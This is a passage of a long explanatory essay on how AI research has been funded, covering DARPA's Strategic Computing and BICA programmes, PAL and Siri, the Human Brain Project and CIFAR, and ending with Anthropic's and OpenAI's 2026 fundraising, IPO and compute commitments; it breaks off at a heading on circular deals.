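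The programme's design combined the ideas of two men who disagreed. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured a pyramid with research facilities and networks at the bottom, then chips, then computer designs, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. He expected advances at each level to make the next one possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the programme to Congress, the White House and the armed services, and wanted to name the products it would deliver. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says Kahn thought this was close to futile, because nobody could predict where the research would lead.

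Cooper got his products, which were a vehicle for the Army that would drive itself, an electronic "associate" to advise Air Force pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy. Each demonstrator was supposed to advance the basic research it depended on. To drive across open country, for example, the vehicle needed software that could interpret camera images. That software needed a much faster computer, and the computer needed new chips. DARPA could therefore work back from the date of a demonstration to what each laboratory had to deliver, and when.

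The demonstrators also brought in companies that could build military equipment. About 60% of the money went to industry, according to the National Research Council, whereas DARPA's earlier AI programmes had depended mainly on a few universities and research institutes. Of the 30 main contractors in software and AI, more than 20 were established defence firms. Some put in their own money. Lockheed-Georgia and McDonnell Aircraft led rival teams on the pilot's associate and each paid half the cost, hoping this would help them win the contract for the next fighter.

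The Navy's system worked best. A program called FRESH, which tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific, did in 90 minutes what had taken the fleet's staff 15 hours. A second program, for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, showed how awkward military sponsorship could be. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearance, so the Navy removed the classified facts every time it sent a version back, and the developers had to improve the program's store of knowledge without seeing them. The other two demonstrators, the vehicle and the pilot's associate, did worse, and DARPA cancelled both. The vehicle passed obstacle-avoidance tests in 1987, but the vision software never became reliable enough for what DARPA had promised.

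### What happened to the billion dollars

DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. The figures in documents that Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act total $1,000,417,775.68 over eleven fiscal years, from 1983 to 1993. That total is close to the planned amount, but the programme does not appear to have gone exactly to plan, judging by the yearly figures in Roland and Shiman's history.

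| Fiscal year | Original plan ($ million) | Actual ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

(The 1986 figure excludes $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University.) The programme got about three-quarters of its planned money over these four years. DARPA had moved some projects to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. Then a deficit-reduction law forced cuts across the government, and because Reagan exempted missile defence, the rest of the Pentagon had to cut more.

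The cuts fell unevenly. Stephen Squires, who managed computer design, protected his prototype machines, which lost less than 4% of their budget, but cut the rest of his programme, including general software and development tools, by 86%. DARPA also bought fewer of the new machines, which slowed software development for them. The vehicle and battle-management teams did not get the parallel computers they had been expecting, and these demonstrators could not drive research without receiving its results.

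The eleven-year total is also a poor measure of what DARPA spent on machine intelligence. By the late 1980s its managers could see that they would miss the goal, and they turned to supercomputers for numerical problems such as weather modelling, still funded under the old budget heading. Congress's auditors noticed this in 1993, but Congress did not ask for an accounting. The documents also don't separate money spent from money committed, and secret programmes both paid into the budget and drew on it. A former DARPA manager thought these secret amounts roughly cancelled out.

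### Did applied work crowd out basic research?

The National Research Council's tables of federal AI funding cover 1984 to 1988. Separating Strategic Computing from the rest gives the following.

| | 1984 ($ million) | 1988 ($ million) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 86.0 | 1.95 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 73.0 | 5.8 |
| Strategic Computing | 49.0 | 115.0 | 2.3 |
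| Total | 105.6 | 274.0 | 2.6 |
| Applied share without Strategic Computing | 22% | 46% | |
| Applied share with Strategic Computing | 58% | 69% | |

Funding for basic AI research nearly doubled in these four years, while prices rose by only about 14%, so Washington did not pay for applications by cutting basic research. The basic share of the total fell from 42% to 31% because funding for applied research grew faster.

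Strategic Computing was not the only cause of the shift toward applied work. The applied share rose by 11 percentage points from a much higher starting point when the programme's funding is included, and it still more than doubled, from 22% to 46%, when that funding is excluded. Most of the growth in other applied work was also military. DARPA's applied spending outside the programme rose from $7 million to $36 million, and that of other defence agencies rose from $0.5 million to $27 million.

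Funding for basic research looks less secure when broken down by source. DARPA's contribution peaked at $44 million in 1987 and fell to $36 million in 1988. The national total stayed level that year only because civilian agencies raised their contribution from $26.5 million to $35 million. The Defense Department's share of basic funding fell from 73% in 1984 to 59% in 1988. The tables end in 1988, and DARPA's drop that year is not enough to establish a trend.

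A bigger problem is how the tables classify spending. DARPA budgeted Strategic Computing as an applied programme, so the tables count all of it as applied research, including university work on new computer designs that another agency might have called basic. They also count all of it as AI, $116 million in 1986, although Roland and Shiman give only $19.8 million for the AI technology part of the programme. Counting only that part as AI would lower the applied share of federal AI spending for 1986 from 68% to about 48%. The demonstrators also used AI, so the true share lies somewhere between the two.

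The tables also don't show what basic research would have received if DARPA had never started the programme. Cooper believed that Congress would not have paid for the programme without the demonstrators. If he was right, most of the applied money was never available for basic research.

### Why no general machine intelligence came out of it

Failure to produce machine intelligence is a fair criticism only of Strategic Computing. Alvey's goal was competitive products, and Bibel complained that the public had mistaken the Fifth Generation project's long-term vision for its actual targets. But all three programmes funded research on machines that reason with stored knowledge, and none of that research led to a general reasoner.

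Part of the reason was that they bet on particular techniques. ICOT changed its plans from stage to stage but stayed with logic programming. DARPA relied heavily on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, had kept its medical rules separate from the part that reasoned with them. This suggested a route from narrow to general AI, since the same reasoning program might serve any field if someone supplied new rules. DARPA tried to build such an all-purpose system, but its contractors could not combine the necessary abilities in one program. Expert systems were also brittle, as McCarthy had warned, and a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless.

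The approach that led to today's general models was peripheral to DARPA's programme. Roland and Shiman mention a "new connectionism", which modelled computers on the connections between brain cells. It influenced the programme in the late 1980s but had faded before the programme ended. Claude and GPT-6 Astra are connectionist systems, neural networks that learn from examples instead of relying on hand-written rules. It would be unfair to blame DARPA for not backing connectionism more strongly, since the hardware was nowhere near ready. The programme's goal was machines that could run ten billion instructions a second, and a single modern AI chip does roughly 100,000 times as many arithmetic operations. Gwern's review of Roland and Shiman's book, *ARPA and SCI*, similarly suggests that many of the goals were premature.

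Strategic Computing's milestones also depended on discoveries that nobody could schedule, whereas the Apollo programme could work to a timetable because its engineers started from established physics. Planning software was mature enough for the Navy to use, but computer vision was not. Roland and Shiman conclude that "no rational plan can hope to connect" components that researchers have yet to invent. Unstable management made matters worse. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom DARPA had hired to turn the two men's ideas into a working plan, all left within months of each other in 1985, and later managers kept changing the strategy.

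People often cite the collapse of the LISP machine market as another cause. LISP, a language McCarthy developed in the late 1950s, was the usual choice for AI programs in the US, and several new companies sold expensive computers designed to run it. DARPA helped create the demand. The Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* describes how Ronald Ohlander, a DARPA manager, set up a scheme to help researchers get the costly machines they needed. Then general-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, improved so fast that few buyers still needed a special machine, and the market collapsed.

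The collapse of the LISP machine market hurt investors and AI's reputation, but it is better evidence of the risk of building an industry around one sponsor's purchases than of the state of the science. Cheaper computers that could run the same programs should have helped researchers. The collapse did more damage because customers were already beginning to doubt expert systems, the main reason to buy a LISP machine.

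### What the programmes left behind

Some of the best results did not depend on reaching machine intelligence. One of DARPA's aims was to train more scientists, and it paid for graduate students to work on AI and fast computers. It also supported MOSIS, a service older than Strategic Computing that made chips to researchers' own designs, so a university group could test an idea without owning a factory. MOSIS never became a commercial business, but it was useful whichever approach to AI turned out to be right.

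Speech recognition met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. The brokerage Charles Schwab used DARPA-funded technology in a telephone service that recognised the names of 13,000 securities, and American forces in Bosnia carried devices that translated spoken English phrases. DARPA had dropped its earlier speech programme in the 1970s, so these results are some evidence that persistence helps. DART, a planning program from the later years of Strategic Computing, helped organise military transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Some supporters say that this alone repaid everything the programme had spent on AI.

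Parallel computing is harder to assess. Squires backed several designs, including the Connection Machine from Thinking Machines, and showed that computers with very many processors could do useful work. But these computers were very difficult to program, and about 90% of the company's machines went to federal agencies or defence contractors, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. Thinking Machines went bankrupt and ICOT's parallel computer had no commercial success either, although both groups were right that much of computing would become parallel.

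John Alic, who wrote the review in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, because a programme with so many aims has no single test of success. Roland and Shiman are more critical of the plan, and doubt that a coordinated push to machine intelligence could ever have worked. But they think DARPA used the money about as well as any government research programme, in practice as a fund for many separate technologies. They also find that the US lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, though much of the credit belongs to private companies and other programmes. Most of the programme's value came from funding separate technologies, which is awkward for a sponsor because the promise of intelligent machines had helped persuade Congress to pay for the programme.

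## Has paying for applications held back work on general intelligence?

Through its Strategic Computing program, DARPA tied research on machine intelligence to military products. By 2005, some of AI's pioneers thought the field had set aside its original goal of human-level AI in favor of useful products.

Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey at SRI, argued in AI Magazine that year that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the jobs people do for pay. Researchers could try to reach that point by building a special system for each job, but Nilsson wanted them to build one general system with a limited set of built-in abilities and teach it jobs, much as an employer trains a new recruit. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of lecture slides, lists some of these jobs, including paralegal, dishwasher, tour guide and marriage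 counsellor. The slides also list 22 technical tools that AI research had produced and fields that used them, from genomics to geology. Nilsson then observes that few people were working toward human-level AI, and asks why. One slide, named after Peter Hart, shows AI imitating younger people as it progresses, from a 40-year-old diagnostician in about 1970 to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005. The date for a ten-year-old child is a question mark.

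McCarthy published a short manifesto in the same magazine, also in 2005. He wrote that near-term applications should not dominate AI research, and that basic researchers should judge their work by how far it advanced human-level AI. He gave playing Go at master level and learning science from the internet as examples of things people could do but programs could not.

Patrick Winston, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, blamed "mechanistic balkanization" at an MIT symposium in 2011. He meant that researchers had divided into groups around techniques, such as neural networks or genetic algorithms, and chose problems that suited their technique. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence If at First You Don't Succeed* quotes Minsky as saying at the same event that robotics made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 70s "and then something went wrong".

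Of the three complaints, only McCarthy's is directly about money. Sponsors can push researchers toward special-purpose systems, and most federal sponsors had reason to. The National Research Council notes that the National Institutes of Health and NASA, for example, pursued AI applications relevant to health care and space exploration. But researchers can divide into groups around techniques without sponsors' influence. Another, simpler explanation for the retreat from general AI is that the problem was too hard. Hardesty and Trafton (2011) write in *Of minds and machines* that researchers "trimmed their sails" once they saw how much computation even ordinary human thinking requires. If this explanation is right, sponsors who paid for general cognition should not have got much further than those who paid for products.

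### DARPA's plan to copy the brain

DARPA became one of those sponsors in the 2000s. In November 2002, Ron Brachman and Zachary Lemnios of its computing office announced a "cognitive systems vision" in an article that service-science.info reposted as *Cognitive Systems*. The most general of the programmes that followed was Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA). A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that specifies how memory, perception, learning and reasoning fit together.

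The blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009) quotes the call for proposals, which set the ultimate goal of approaching human performance "in a wide range of situations". An appendix listed about 400 functions of the human brain, including imprinting, frustration and learning about tastes.

People inside the programme disagreed about how general its goal was. Randall O'Reilly of the University of Colorado, who led one of the teams, said in Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* that the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". In the same article, DARPA's programme manager, David Gunning, said the goal was more capable software for specific applications, not general systems that think like people. As a manager at a defence agency, he had good reason to emphasise applications, whatever he privately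 hoped for.

The design phase began in October 2005 with eight teams and cost $9.5 million, or about $1.2 million per team. One team, at George Mason University in Virginia, thought that human-level cognition required a central notion of self (*BICA Project*). *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (De Jong, Samsonovich and Ascoli, 2008) describes the team's program, which stored its experiences as "mental states", each belonging to a version of the self at a particular time. This let it compare what it knew now with what it or someone else had believed earlier. The team finished a specification and a prototype of the core parts.

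They also proposed tests that a program could not pass with specialist knowledge. In one, the player has to escape from a maze by outwitting a guard behind a glass wall. Partway through, the game sometimes replaces the guard with the player's own reflection, which copies every move, and the player has to tell them apart from behaviour alone. Most of the students who tried it succeeded within 10 to 20 attempts. DARPA also commissioned a "cognitive decathlon", a set of tests of skills such as visual perception and memory. BICA therefore had a set of tests worked out before anyone built the full systems, which the speech programme of the 1970s had lacked.

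### Did the second phase ever start?

Gunning said in 2006 that DARPA hoped to invite proposals that autumn for a second phase, in which teams would build and test fuller models within four to five years. In March 2007 the Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, reported that DARPA had "quietly killed" the project. But in August 2007, Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* reported that the second phase was under way and that DARPA was seeking proposals. According to *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* (2007), a summary of the Star-Ledger story, the second phase would have cost $50–100 million. The Kurzweil Library's *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (2007) reports that O'Reilly compared the effort to the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

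The budget documents that DARPA sends to Congress each February support the Star-Ledger's account. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2006) lists the programme as "Bio-Inspired Cognition" and describes work still to be done, including a comparison of brain-inspired systems with traditional AI. The 2007 edition lists only past accomplishments for the programme, though it includes plans for the programmes listed beside it. The 2008 edition omits the programme. The George Mason team's final report, from March 2008, discusses the second phase only as a "vision". DARPA may have invited proposals before changing its mind, but there is no sign that it paid anyone to start building. Route Fifty was probably working from an out-of-date description of the programme.

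DARPA refused to explain why the second phase did not go ahead, and one of the neuroscientists involved said, "All we know is it's dead". The usual explanation, that the agency found the phase too ambitious, is therefore speculation. Any such reluctance had passed by 2009, when DARPA was planning a programme called Physical Intelligence, meant to demonstrate "the first intelligence engineered from first principles".

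A shortage of money does not explain the cancellation well either. Congress cut $41 million from DARPA's cognitive computing budget for 2007, but none of it came from the group of learning programmes that included BICA. In February 2006 DARPA planned to spend $33.1 million on this group in 2007. Two years later its figures for the same programmes still came to $33.1 million, with no mention of BICA. The second phase would have been expensive, though. Over four or five years, it would have cost $10–25 million a year, or 30–75% of the group's budget.

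DARPA therefore seems to have given up BICA in favour of other research on learning. Some of that research was applied, such as software that learned military planning by watching officers do it, but some was as general as anything in BICA. For 2009, DARPA planned a "general-purpose algorithm which could start with zero knowledge of its environment" and learn its structure. This plan was closer than the George Mason design to how developers build general models today.

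BICA is weak evidence for either side, because DARPA stopped after the design phase and nobody found out whether any of the architectures would have worked. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, later took up brain-based architectures with a narrower aim. IARPA's *ICArUS* describes a programme to model "sensemaking", or how people find patterns and causes in sparse or noisy data.

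### The assistant that became Siri

DARPA budgeted about $198 million from 2005 to 2009 for the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), a programme to build software that would help commanders and office staff and improve with use. That figure includes planned amounts for the last two years and is roughly 20 times the cost of BICA's design phase.

By 2007 PAL's software could prepare briefings, sort email and learn which tasks a user was doing. SRI led the programme's largest project, and in 2007 some of its people founded Siri to turn the idea into a product. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put the assistant on the iPhone a year later. Siri could set a reminder or find a restaurant, but it could not learn an unfamiliar job.

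PAL had started with broader aims. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020) points out that an intelligent system needs many abilities that work together, and PAL tried to combine several of them. Its 2006 plans included methods for learning in one field and applying the knowledge in "a new unanticipated domain". The plans for the next two years left this out, although another DARPA programme continued to work on the problem. Most of the 2008 plans were for testing PAL on particular military systems, such as the Army's Command Post of the Future, or adapting it to them. The 2009 plans still included some broader research, such as work on a system that could examine its own behaviour and learn from it.

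Congress cut PAL's budget even though the program was useful. DARPA had planned to spend $63 million on it in 2007, but the cut left only $33 million, later raised to $39 million. The whole cognitive computing budget also fell far short of what DARPA had planned in February 2005.

| Fiscal year | Plan in February 2005 ($ million) | Later figure ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 200.8 | 159.2 |
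| 2007 | 241.0 | 165.4 |
| 2008 | 263.4 | 174.7 |
| 2009 | 274.2 | 122.8 |
| 2010 | 301.2 | 132.6 |
| 2011 | 309.2 | 90.1 |

Over the six years, cognitive computing got 53% of what DARPA had planned. The plan comes from DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005). The later figures come from the 2007 and 2008 documents and from the 2010 and 2011 editions of DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*. The figures for 2008 and 2011 are budgets, not final accounts.

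Congress was responsible for part of the shortfall, but it did not single out this research every year. For 2008 it cut cognitive computing by 2.7% and DARPA as a whole by 4.3%, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA). DARPA attributed the lower 2009 budget to moving PAL's maturing technology into a more applied part of the defence budget and reducing other programmes as they prepared for military use. This is more relevant to McCarthy's complaint, because money left the research budget when a project began to work, and no general research of the same size replaced it there. DARPA may have started other AI research under different headings, which the table would not include.

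### Long-term funding in Europe and Canada

The Human Brain Project is a better test of what happens when a sponsor gives researchers plenty of time. The European Commission chose it as a flagship project in 2013 and supported it for ten years, at a cost of hundreds of millions of euros. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had claimed in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within a decade. The project also included work on computers modelled on the brain.

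Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 complaining that the project was too narrow and badly run. They objected especially to its leaders' decision to drop much of the research on cognition from the core programme. A mediation committee agreed with many of the criticisms in 2015, and the project replaced its leadership structure. By the time the project ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases, a shared computing platform and some novel hardware, but no simulation of a whole human brain and no general AI.

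The Human Brain Project went wrong because its sponsor had committed too much money to one group's idea of the right approach, as Japan had done with logic programming, not because of pressure for a quick product. Most of the project's scientists, though, wanted to understand the brain, and general AI would have been a by-product.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) also funded long-term work, but on a much smaller scale. In 2004, when most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, it started a programme on neural computation led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among its members. CIFAR brought together people who would otherwise have worked alone, and paid for meetings and some of their research without asking for a product. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won ImageNet, a competition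 in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

The success of neural networks undermines Winston's complaint. In 2011 he had named them as an example of the narrow specialties that were distracting researchers from fundamental problems. At the same symposium, Chomsky dismissed statistical methods for learning language, which are the basis of today's language models. Neither man could have foreseen this, but a sponsor who followed their advice would have withdrawn from the approach that led to general models. Dividing the field by technique had allowed research on neural networks to continue while they were unpopular.

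CIFAR's part is easy to exaggerate. People remember this small programme because it succeeded, and have forgotten others like it that did not. Universities and other public funders also supported the three researchers. The 2012 program did not even use the method for training deep networks that had made Hinton's group prominent in 2006. Much of what it depended on came from consumer products: graphics chips that Nvidia had developed for video games, and more than a million labelled photographs, mostly from the web.

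### How selling products led to general models

Companies built today's general models, which is the strongest evidence that paying for applications has not held back work on general intelligence. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network on which modern language models rely. They tested it mainly on translation, one of AI's oldest applications and already a Google product. The same design also worked for writing, programming and much else. Developers now use product revenue to help pay for the next, more general model.

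Applications used to favour narrow systems and now favour general ones, partly because of cost. Suppose a special-purpose system costs $5 million per task, while a general model costs $200 million to build and $1 million to adapt to each task. For three tasks, the special-purpose systems cost $15 million and the general model $203 million. At 50 tasks both cost $250 million, and beyond that the general model is cheaper. A defence agency that wants three demonstrators will therefore buy three special-purpose systems, while a company with millions of customers has good reason to build one model for all of them, if it knows how.

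The proviso matters because in the 1980s and 1990s nobody knew how to build the general model at any price. Money for applications could not have favoured generality, and companies paid for little research into how to achieve it. Two of the companies that later took the lead also started with the goal of general AI and no product to sell. DeepMind's founders raised money from investors in 2010 and sold the company to Google in 2014, and Google then paid for years of research that earned little. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit supported by donors. Much of the money for the risky early work therefore came from sources other than applications, which paid for the later expansion.

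DeepMind also met one of McCarthy's two challenges. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but it could only play Go. A task that seems to require general intelligence may have a narrow solution, so a sponsor who pays for success at that task may get nothing more general.

### How much of the charge survives

McCarthy was right that the research needs time. Neural networks had little to offer customers for long periods, and they needed sponsors who did not insist on results. DARPA's record in the 2000s also supports him, since it ended BICA before anyone could test the designs and let PAL's broadest aim lapse as the software approached military use. But time was not enough for the Human Brain Project. CIFAR combined patience with a small stake, so it would have lost little if it had been wrong.

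Nilsson was largely right about design. Developers now train one model on a wide range of material and then teach it particular jobs, which is close to what he proposed in 2005. He was wrong only if he equated special-purpose work with commercial work. The transformer came from work on a single application, and commercial demand has since made general models the industry's main product.

The claim that paying for applications held back general AI for decades is much weaker. Neural network researchers lacked the necessary chips and data until about 2010, and a larger research budget in the 1990s would not have supplied them. More money for unfashionable ideas might have brought the 2012 breakthrough forward by a few years, though there is no good way to measure this. Sponsors' demand for products probably narrowed the range of ideas researchers tried more than it delayed neural networks.

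## What does building general AI cost now, and where does the money come from?

DeepMind and OpenAI both outgrew their first backers within a few years. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and then covered its losses. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. OpenAI announced in December 2015 that donors had pledged $1 billion, but later said it had received only about $130.5 million in gifts.

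In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could accept investment. Microsoft put in $1 billion and became its exclusive supplier of cloud computing (computers rented over the internet). By late October 2025 Microsoft had backed OpenAI with $13.75 billion and owned 27% of it, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. OpenAI had just agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

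It became usual for cloud companies to invest in AI developers in return for shares, or notes they can convert into shares. The developer agrees to rent the cloud company's computers, so much of the investment returns as sales. If later investors pay a higher price for the developer's shares, the cloud company also records a gain on its stake. Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, and its cloud division became Anthropic's main partner for training models. In the third quarter of 2025, the stake added $9.5 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit, more than Amazon had committed in total.

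Private rounds grew just as fast. Financial Express (2026) lists most of Anthropic's.

| Date | Sum raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | |
| April 2022 | $580 million | |
| May 2023 | $450 million | |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |

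OpenAI announced its largest funding round in March 2026, with $122 billion of committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion. Most of the money came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion. That made it the largest on record, ahead of the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately, so Anthropic's suppliers provided about a quarter of the $107.3 billion total. A small part of that total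 went to existing shareholders who were selling. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares that employees and noteholders could still claim.

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November, and their price has varied widely. They closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a first-day high of $115.10 and a low of $73.85 six days later. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* reports that they traded at $126.00 on 4 December.

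### What the money pays for

Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that paying customers used at most 27% of this compute and free users at most 7%. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, therefore went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The split is approximate because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides shared computers between these uses.

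The cost of building more capable models also includes salaries. In six months, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that it spent another $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and fees to partners. Given its operating loss of $693 million, this leaves about $11.4 billion for research and administration, or nearly $23 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was far more than the cost of serving customers, but it made a loss because it spent so heavily on research.

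Anthropic's compute spending rose sharply in the third quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute expenses for the first nine months were $14.4 billion (329%) higher than a year earlier. That implies about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. At that pace, Anthropic spends as much on compute every nine or ten days as DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in eleven years. Adjusted for inflation, matching DARPA's total would take about four weeks.

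Anthropic paid for most of this from sales. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half, though NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) notes that the timing of payments helped. Investors and lenders supplied $110.8 billion in the same six months, and most of that was still in the bank in June. By then, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.7 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. The company has so far spent very little money, as Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but it raised the money to pay much larger bills in the future.

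### A $66 billion loss in a profitable quarter

In the second quarter, Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, but had a net loss of $66.3 billion. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion. The difference between the operating and net results comes mostly from convertible notes, loans that an investor can swap for shares.

Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion, in return for a note that the investor can swap for 1% of the company's shares. Those shares are worth $1 billion. If the company's value then rises to $250 billion, the shares and the note are each worth $2.5 billion. The company's accounts treat the note as a debt, so they now show a debt of $2.5 billion and a loss of $1.5 billion, though the company has paid nothing. Anthropic's valuation grew about 2.5-fold between its February and May funding rounds.

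| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Serving customers | −2.4 |
| Sales, marketing and partners' fees | −3.2 |
| Research and administration | −11.4 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Change in value of agreements to issue more notes | −8.8 |
| Other items | +1.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

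(The figures for research and administration and for other items are what remains after subtracting the others, and rounding accounts for small differences.)

The loss used no cash, but it reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once noteholders swap their notes for shares. The loss is a poor guide to how the business is doing, because the accounts would have shown a gain if Anthropic's value had fallen.

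In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), the loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### How much growth do the commitments assume?

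Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments varied through the autumn. Reuters reported $518 billion in September from a confidential draft, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion from the public filing in October. The two figures count different things, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic left the total blank in October, put it at $895.4 billion on 2 November, and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. The November total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals with no fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

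The latest total is about 13 times annualised third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. That ratio overstates how reckless the plan is, because the payments run until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives enough detail to break the payments down by period.

| Period | Commitments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
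| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The hardest period is from late 2027 to 2030, when Anthropic must pay about three times as much each year for compute as it was spending in the third quarter of 2026. Compute cost it 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and about 58 cents in the third. If it spends half its revenue on compute, it will need revenue averaging about $234 billion a year in that period, which means growing from $67.8 billion by 55% to 60% a year until 2029. If it spends 80%, growth of about 32% a year is enough, but that would leave little for salaries.

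Both rates are far below Anthropic's growth rate in 2026. If revenue kept growing by 47% every quarter, it would pass $234 billion a year within twelve months. But few companies of Anthropic's size have grown by more than 50% a year for three years in a row, and Anthropic expects its growth to slow, possibly sharply. The calculation also assumes Anthropic signs no more contracts, although it signed many in 2026.

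Dario Amodei said on a podcast early in 2026 that if a developer bought computing capacity for tenfold annual growth and got only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Anthropic evidently hasn't bought that much. It also has more than $230 billion, including the proceeds of the share sale, which is enough to pay its compute commitments for more than two years with no customers.

### OpenAI, the cloud companies and the smaller laboratories

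OpenAI has larger spending plans than Anthropic and weaker recent sales. In November 2025 Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Press reports in February 2026 said the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* relays a report that its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November. If the $600 billion plan still holds, it is 12 times annualised revenue. Anthropic's commitments up to the end of 2030 are less than seven times its annualised revenue. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure is a plan, Anthropic's is a sum of contracts, and Anthropic's revenue includes fees that its cloud partners keep.

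The largest technology companies spend more than either of them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. These sums can't be added to the developers' commitments without double counting, because a data centre that Amazon builds this year may be one that Anthropic has agreed to rent until 2036. Much of the initial spending on general AI therefore comes from companies that earn their profits from advertising, online shopping and office software, and that expect developers to pay them back.

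Laboratories with other ideas about how to reach general AI have raised far less. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion that year and another $2 billion by April 2025. It plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. Yann LeCun thinks language models are a dead end and wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves. His company, AMI Labs, announced a first round of about $1 billion in March 2026. Together these rounds would cover about five weeks of Anthropic's compute bill. Still, investors do fund unfashionable approaches, at least when the founder is famous. These rounds total hundreds of times what DARPA spent on the design phase of BICA, its brain-inspired programme.

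### Circular deals

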